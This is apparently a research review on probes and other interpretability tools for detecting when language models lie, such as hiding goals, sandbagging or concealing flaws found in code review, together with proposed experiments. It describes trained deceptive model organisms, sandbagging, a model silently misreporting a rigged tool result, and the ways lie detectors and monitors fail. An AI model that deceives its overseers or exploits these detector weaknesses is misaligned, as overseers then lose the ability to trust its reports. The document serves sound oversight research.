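| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted → trained | AUROC, prompted → trained |
|---|---|---|
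| Apollo: a probe on the model's answer | 0.85 → 0.52 | 0.91 → 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie: a probe on its reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 → 0.65 | 0.87 → 0.75 |
| Unrelated Questions: a classifier on output probabilities | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.93 → 0.62 |

A fourth detector, a language model that read the organisms' written reasoning, scored 0.82. It had an advantage because the researchers had selected lies that were visible in the reasoning.

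To find the cause of the drop, they prompted ordinary models to show the gender behaviour. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on these lies, so the training itself seems to have weakened it. The other two detectors were near chance even without the training, which suggests that they could not detect this kind of lie.

*Telling FIBS* includes a direct comparison with the Did-You-Lie probe on the seven behaviours that both studies tested. Its main probe had a median AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.75 in the earlier study. The researchers changed several things at once:

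- **Training data:** The Did-You-Lie probe learned from answers about which country a city is in. The newer probe learned from the much larger and more varied FIBS collection.
- **Activations:** The Did-You-Lie probe reads one layer at one token, while the newer probe reads six layers over many tokens.
- **Test cases:** The newer study used only the organisms built on the newer Qwen model, with different questions and different honest answers.
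- **Reasoning:** In this comparison, the newer probe scored denials with the written reasoning, which states the hidden goal, still in the input. Without the reasoning, and with a follow-up question added, its median on the same seven behaviours was 0.90.

Hollinsworth and colleagues could separate only part of this. Single-layer linear probes trained on FIBS had median AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.86, depending on the layer. So even with the best layer, the more complex probe accounts for nearly half of the improvement. On the maths organism there was no improvement (0.70 compared with 0.74).

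The newer study largely answers the earlier one on whether activations contain a signal that separates these lies from honest answers, but it makes less progress towards a detector that an overseer could rely on. Catching 40% of lies at a 2% false-alarm rate corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 0.69, not far above the Did-You-Lie probe's 0.65. This comparison is rough because the two studies set their thresholds differently.

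Cooney and colleagues describe two hopes for lie detectors. The *weak hope* is that detectors will be one useful auditing tool among several. The *strong hope* is that they will support claims such as "there is less than a 5% chance that this model believes it has this goal". The October results strengthen the case for the weak hope but fall well short of justifying the strong one.

Both studies of hidden goals also have a limitation that Cooney and colleagues call circularity. To label a denial as a lie, researchers have to establish what the model believes, which is already a form of lie detection. Both studies did this by reading the model's reasoning, so their tests leave out models that hide a goal without writing about it. An overseer would need a probe most in those cases.

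### Detectors that learn one kind of lie

A detector that works when a model hides its goals may still fail when a model hides what it found. Hopkins and colleagues collected about 200,000 examples from open-weight models in 12 settings designed to make them lie. They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer whether they had lied, training on half of the kinds of lie and testing on the rest. On the kinds used in training, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On the others, it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than asking the original model.

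Whether a detector worked on a new kind of lie seemed to depend on how similar that lie was, on the surface, to those it was trained on. A detector trained on false claims of being unable to read pictures made of text characters also worked on deliberately bad chess moves. But detectors trained on other kinds of lie almost completely failed on *sandbagging*, in which a model hides an ability or underperforms on purpose. A reviewer that recognises a flaw but doesn't report it is doing something similar, so its lies may also be hard to detect without training examples of the same kind.

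Poor labels may explain part of the failure. When a stronger model reviewed the labels with full information, about 25% changed. Hopkins and colleagues also suggest that some apparent lies were reflexes, and that a prompt can change what a model believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that only 0.74% of their labels are wrong, since most of the falsehoods in their data can be checked against the transcript. Hopkins and colleagues tested only fine-tuning, and they leave open whether methods that read activations would transfer better.

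Probes can also confuse truth with following instructions. Von Klinski and colleagues tested existing probes for this error. In one example, a model has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. "(13)" is correct but breaks the instruction, while "[11]" is wrong but follows it. On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the existing probes usually ranked the wrong answer as more truthful, and the Did-You-Lie probe had an AUROC of 0.14. The exception was a probe whose scores were also reversed on other tests.

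Suppose a manager prompts a model to approve the code for release. Reporting "No vulnerabilities found" follows that instruction, so a probe with this fault would tend to score the report as honest even if it is false. Fixing the fault may not be enough. On Gemma 4 31B, the Did-You-Lie probe did almost perfectly on this test and two similar ones, but it scored only 0.17 when true and false answers followed the same role-play prompt.

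### How far a hidden finding resembles a hidden goal

A model that hides a flaw it found, like a model that hides a goal, denies something that it represents as true, and an honest model could write the same words. The results on hidden goals are therefore some reason to expect that a probe could detect hidden findings. But a hidden goal is stored in the model's weights, so it remains when a researcher deletes the written reasoning and asks again. A finding comes from a single review. If the model noticed the flaw while writing the reasoning that was deleted, the result of a probe on the shortened transcript would depend on whether the model notices the flaw again. Researchers should therefore run the probe on the original activations or keep the reasoning in the input.

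Findings may also be easier to detect in one respect, because the flawed code is already in the conversation, like the example of bad maths that preceded the jump from 63% to 93%. A model may represent "there is a flaw in line 40" more definitely than "I am the kind of model that underperforms at maths".

Hidden-goal studies and code review differ more in their honest answers than in their lies, because a model can truthfully deny a hidden goal without searching for anything, whereas an honest "no bugs found" depends on a search. The hidden-goal studies mostly compare a model's lies about what it is hiding with the same model's honest answers about behaviour it does not have. The equivalent in code review would be to compare a model's denials after it found a flaw with its denials after it found none. Both the own-signal and the missing-signal hypotheses predict that a probe can tell these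 apart. But a lie detector that worked perfectly on hidden findings could still give the same score to a model that searched carefully and found nothing as to one that never searched and didn't claim to have.

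## Telling the judgment apart from what travels with it

Suppose a probe separates reviews in which a language model searched a file and found nothing from reviews in which it did not search. The two sets will differ in other ways too. Reviews with a search are probably longer, contain phrases such as "I checked each function", and end in a firmer verdict. If they come from a different collection of code, they also cover different topics. A probe can use any of these differences, and a high AUROC doesn't show which one it used.

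### Words that give the answer away

Probes for harmful requests show how large this problem can be. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained such probes on the last-layer activations of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. The probes were right more than 98% of the time on requests from the datasets they were trained on, but their accuracy often fell sharply on new datasets. One probe for Gemma 3 27B detected none of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard collection. A simpler classifier that only counts words and short phrases was right 84% to 100% of the time on the original datasets, so a probe could do well there by detecting vocabulary.

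Wang and colleagues then made the harmful requests harmless without changing their structure, for example by turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". Accuracy fell by 60 to 90 percentage points because the probes still classified the edited requests as harmful. With Llama 3.1 8B, a probe classified only 21% of the edited HarmBench requests as harmless, but 98% when the researchers reworded the same requests. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process".

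Two papers from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) report similar failures. In *The Illusion of Intent*, probes for malicious requests had an AUROC of 1.0, which fell below 0.10 when the researchers removed the most telling words. The probes then ranked most malicious requests below harmless ones, apparently because the remaining words were misleading. The paper proposes training on pairs of requests that share vocabulary but differ in intent, which helped in a small pilot.

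*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* is closer to a false review, because it concerns what a model does, not what a user asks. It tested probes for sandbagging, sycophancy and bias. Removing text that reveals the behaviour, such as the system prompt or the model's written reasoning, lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points. The researchers also trained models to show a behaviour without mentioning it. On these models, the probes scored 0.58 for bias and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.74 and 0.89 on unfiltered transcripts.

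Some probes detect more than words. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) found that probes trained on a base model still reached an AUROC of up to 0.99 after the model was fine-tuned with a cipher that disguises the characters. Hollinsworth and colleagues' lie detector kept a median AUROC of about 0.9 after they deleted the written reasoning. Researchers therefore have to measure the amount of leakage for each probe. For an empty search, they could train an ordinary text classifier on the same transcripts, cut off at the token where the probe reads. If the classifier does as well as the probe, an overseer doesn't need the probe.

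### Format, length and difficulty

A probe can also succeed by recognising where an example came from. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Qwen3-14B to distinguish three kinds of reasoning, each represented by a different benchmark. The probe was 100% accurate, but its accuracy fell to about 33.5%, which is chance, after the researchers removed the linear effects of the benchmark, the number of answer options and the response length.

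This does not prove that the model represents all three kinds of reasoning alike, because each kind came from only one benchmark. Removing everything related to the benchmark also removes everything related to the kind of reasoning, and no statistical correction can separate two labels that always occur together. If every searched review came from one collection of code and every unsearched one from another, a researcher would have to collect new data to tell the effect of searching from the effect of the collection.

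*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, shows how to collect such data. It uses a two-by-two design in which test questions and ordinary requests each appear in structured and free-form versions. Probes thought to detect whether a model knew it was being tested responded mostly to the structured format.

Problem difficulty is a harder confound to spot than format. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, examined claims that a probe can predict from the first few tokens of a model's reasoning whether the answer will be right. Bulut closely reproduced one such result, with an AUROC of 0.849 after four tokens, but the AUROC was 0.496, about chance, when Bulut compared only right and wrong attempts at the same problem. A measure of each problem's difficulty that ignored the attempt being predicted reached an AUROC of 0.873 on 192,000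 solutions by DeepSeek-R1.

The reason is that the overall AUROC is an average of two quantities:

AUROC = *λ* · AUROC(same problem) + (1 − *λ*) · AUROC(different problems)

Here *λ* is the share of right-wrong pairs in which both attempts are at the same problem. A probe that detects only the problem gives both attempts the same score, so its same-problem AUROC is exactly 0.5. If *λ* is 0.05 and the probe's AUROC across different problems is 0.9, its overall AUROC is 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.88, which is high even though the probe can't tell right attempts from wrong ones at the same problem. With only one attempt per problem, *λ* is zero, and the test can't measure whether the probe detects anything specific to an attempt.

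The same applies to reviews. A model may search some files more carefully than others, for example because they look risky. A probe that detects risky-looking code would then appear to detect whether the model searched. To rule this out, a researcher needs reviews of the same file, some in which the model searched it and some in which it didn't.

### What control tasks can rule out

The random-label check mentioned at the start catches probes that have memorised their labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed it with probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For the *control task*, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag out of 45 and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. Since the tags have no linguistic meaning, a probe can do well only by identifying each word and memorising its tag.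 The gap between the two accuracies is the probe's *selectivity*:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are almost equally accurate, but the neural network can memorise nearly any labelling, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

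*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks, which tag words at random, do not resemble language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always gets the same tag, so a probe does best by memorising each word's tag. A good control should instead let the probe use the shortcut the researcher is worried about.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for written reasoning. Its probes predict whether copying an activation from a chain of reasoning will help a model reach the answer. Copying helps more often when the activation comes from early in the chain, so a probe could make useful predictions from position alone. To test for this, one control gives all activations from the same position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each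 position. On average, the probes beat the second control by 0.26 to 0.28 in AUROC, so they detected more than position.

For reviews, a researcher could create a control task by giving each file a random label, or by shuffling the "searched" labels among reviews of equal length. But control tasks can't rule out that a probe is detecting a different signal that accompanies the intended one. A probe that detects the model's upcoming verdict would have high selectivity, because the verdict is in the activations.

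### Why honest transcripts are not enough

In a hypothetical test, a model reviews 400 files, searching each whole file for a hard-coded password and reporting the result honestly. Half of the files contain one. A probe that reads only the upcoming verdict classifies all 400 reviews correctly, and so does a probe that reads what the search found. The test then adds 400 reviews of the same files in which the prompt tells the model to report the opposite of what it found. The verdict probe gets every new review wrong, so its accuracy over all 800 falls to 50%, while the other probe still classifies every review correctly.

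A linear probe also can't solve the combined set by adding up the verdict and the instruction. It can classify at most three of the four groups correctly, which gives 75% accuracy at most, and its AUROC stays at 0.5. A nonlinear probe could solve it by reversing the verdict whenever it detects the instruction to lie, which is another reason to keep the probe linear.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, demonstrated the problem with a simple game. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should reveal it to an ally and give the opposite value to a rival. On ally trials, the true bit and the answer that the game calls for are always equal, so a probe trained on those trials could be detecting either one. Jayabahu calls this *perfect aliasing*. On rival trials the two labels are opposites, so for any probe

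AUROC for the truth + AUROC for the expected answer = 1

Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma 2 9B to play the game, and the model then lied on every rival trial in the test. A probe trained on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth on rival trials, but 0.994 for the expected answer. Probes trained on a mixture of ally and rival trials scored 1.000 for the truth on the same activations, so the first probe's low score doesn't show that the model had stopped representing the truth. The letters that stood for 0 and 1 changed on every trial, so the probes couldn't succeed by detecting a particular letter.

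The mixed probes had about twice as many training examples, which may explain part of the improvement. They also needed labeled examples of lies, which an overseer may not have. Still, accuracy on honest data was clearly a poor guide to performance on rival trials. In a version with Llama 3.1 8B, two probes that were perfect on ally trials scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials.

A probe for a stated bit might only be reading a copy of the prompt. Jayabahu therefore built a version in which the model has to infer the bit. For example, the prompt gives the lengths of two queues, 74 and 21 items, and says the bit is 1 if the first queue is shorter. In Gemma 2 9B, a mixed probe could read a stated bit by layer 4 of 42. For an inferred bit, it was at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000. An empty-search judgment is also an inference, so a probe for it will probably need a later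 layer. However, none of the models lied reliably about an inferred bit, so the clearest result applies only to information the prompt states outright.

### When a correct answer and the model's opinion disagree

Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separated whether an answer is correct from whether the model thinks it is, two other labels that usually agree. Lu had four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answer mathematics questions and questions about film actors. After each answer, the model had to say whether it believed the answer was correct. The probes read the last token of the answer, before the model was asked for this judgment.

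The informative cases are wrong answers that the model endorsed and right answers that it rejected. Lu computed a direction by subtracting the average activation for wrong answers from the average for right ones, without using the model's opinions. When applied to the other subject, this direction ranked endorsed wrong answers above rejected right ones in all eight tests, with AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.87. A probe trained to detect correctness therefore mostly measured the model's opinion.

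This would limit the probe's use to a developer who wants to catch missed flaws, because the probe would miss the same flaws as the model. It still suggests that a model represents its own conclusion, since the model's opinion is then the part that transfers best between subjects. But Lu notes that a model may endorse an answer because it seems familiar or reads fluently. The model could endorse "No vulnerabilities found" for the same reasons, without any search.

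### A test that crosses the item, the search and the report

No published study appears to have applied this approach to empty searches. A suitable experiment would vary three things independently:

- **Item:** each file has one version with a hard-coded password in its second half and one without.
- **Search:** the model looks for passwords in the whole file, in the first half only, or not at all.
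- **Report:** the prompt tells the model to answer honestly or to swap "yes" and "no".

That makes 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 conditions, so 200 files would give 2,400 transcripts. When the model is not looking for passwords, it looks for misspelled comments, which keeps the code and the amount of work about the same. It writes no notes during the review. At the end, it says whether its review found a password, using two letters whose meanings change each time.

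The table shows what should happen inside the model and in its answers if it follows the instructions:

| Password | Search for it | Empty-search signal | "Found" signal | Honest answer | Swapped answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Full | On | Off | No | Yes |
| Absent | Partial | Weaker | Off | No | Yes |
| Absent | None | Off | Off | No | Yes |
| Present | Full | Off | On | Yes | No |
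| Present | Partial | Weaker | Off | No | Yes |
| Present | None | Off | Off | No | Yes |

Under the own-signal hypothesis, the model has both signals. Under the missing-signal hypothesis, it has only the "found" signal.

The key comparison uses a file without a password, which the model either searches fully or does not search at all. The file and the answer are the same in both cases, so a probe can't use either to tell the cases apart. However, the model also represents which task it was given, and a probe could read that instead. One solution is to put an identical marker line before and after the file and train the probe on the change in activation between the two. This cancels the task signal only approximately, because the model may represent its task more strongly at one marker than at the other.

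An AUROC of about 0.5 would favour the missing-signal hypothesis. A much higher one could come from either an empty-search signal or a record of coverage. Full searches that found the password can distinguish the two, because a probe reading a record of coverage should score them as high as empty searches, while a probe reading an empty-search signal should score them low. The probe's training data contained no "found" signal, so there is no particular reason to expect low scores on these cases unless the probe is reading an empty-search signal.

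If the signal is just as strong after a search of half the file as after a full search, it probably represents "I looked and saw nothing". If it is weaker, it may represent a conclusion about the whole file.

If a file contains a password but the model was not told to look for one, there should be no "found" signal. If there is, the model notices passwords anyway, and the "no search" condition does not work as intended. Researchers also need to check the swapped answers separately in each row. The correct swapped answer is "yes" in five of the six rows, so a model that always answered "yes" would seem to follow the instruction 83% of the time. Two of Jayabahu's models similarly gave rivals the same value on every trial, so they appeared to lie about half the time.

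### Testing whether the model uses the signal

Even a probe that passes this test may read information the model doesn't use. In Jayabahu's game, the mixed probe could read the truth perfectly, but adding its direction to the activations of the model that always lied to rivals made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful.

In a steering experiment on empty searches, a researcher could ask the model whether a file contains a password and allow three answers: "yes", "no" and "I did not check". The researcher would take the direction that separates complete searches that found nothing from no search at all, and add it to the model's activations while the model answers about a file it has not searched. If the model uses this direction to reach its verdict, its answer should change from "I did not check" to "no". Subtracting the direction after a complete search that found nothing should change the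 answer from "no" to "I did not check".

This test is much stronger when some prompts tell the model to swap its "yes" and "no" answers. A direction that carries the judgment should produce "no" under honest reporting and "yes" under swapped reporting, while one that only promotes the answer "no" would do so in both cases. With an agent, adding the direction early should also make it stop searching sooner, which can be checked without relying on its answer.

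The comparison should also include random directions of the same size. Sahoo and colleagues found that steering between kinds of reasoning restored accuracy in 40.0% of cases, while steering in random directions did so in 31.7%. The difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.286). Without the random directions, the 40.0% could have been mistaken for evidence of a causal role.

### Turning activations into text

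All of these tests need labels, and labels are expensive. *Natural language autoencoders* translate an activation into an English description without any labels for what the activation contains. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed them at Anthropic. One model, the verbalizer, receives a single activation and writes a description. A second model, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training rewards descriptions that allow a close match, measured by

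fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error / total variance)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average activation scores 0. The researchers first trained both models on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised the scores to between 0.6 and 0.8.

In one of their cases, Claude Opus 4.6 made a false report after using a tool to solve an arithmetic problem. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491, but the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had already worked out 491 before calling the tool, and a separate method for tracing influences inside the model supported this. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave the answer, so the researchers think it noticed the mismatch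 at that point and had not planned to deceive. They found this without training a probe for ignored tool results.

Researchers can also use the descriptions to steer the model. In another example, Opus 4.6 chose an even number, against the user's request, because the system prompt rewarded even numbers. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one activation, converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. A researcher could likewise change "found no password" to "has not checked for passwords" and see whether the verdict changes.

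But these descriptions often contain false details, and a match does not show that a description is true. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. "A careful code review that found no problems" might help to reconstruct activations from almost any code review, whether or not a search took place, because the phrase conveys the topic and the likely ending.

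More training doesn't reliably solve this. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that more training made descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also added unsupported details. Chen proposes rewarding descriptions for capturing a range of compatible activations instead of a single one, and found that this slowed the growth of unsupported details. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether descriptions reveal hidden knowledge, the influence of a misleading hint, and a silent fabrication. Every score improved early in training, but some later got worse.

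A description can also omit a judgment that is present in the activations. Poulis and colleagues found that the truth direction accounted for only about 1% of the variation in activations on their five-city counting task. If an empty-search signal is equally small, omitting it would lower the reconstruction score by at most about 0.01, while current autoencoders already leave 0.2 to 0.4 unexplained. Training therefore barely rewards the verbalizer for including it, so its absence from a set of descriptions is weak evidence that the model has no such signal.

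Researchers could therefore use natural language autoencoders instead of labels to look for a signal, but they would still need labels to test it. Anthropic's researchers faced the same problem when they used descriptions to detect whether a model suspected it was being tested. They couldn't observe the suspicion directly, so they varied how realistic the tests were and checked that the descriptions mentioned testing less often when the tests were more realistic. The 12 conditions would allow a similar check here. A grader who doesn't know the condition could count how often the descriptions mention a search that found nothing, and researchers could then compare the counts across the rows of the table. At about 500 tokens per description, describing one activation from each of the 2,400 transcripts would take about 1.2 million tokens.
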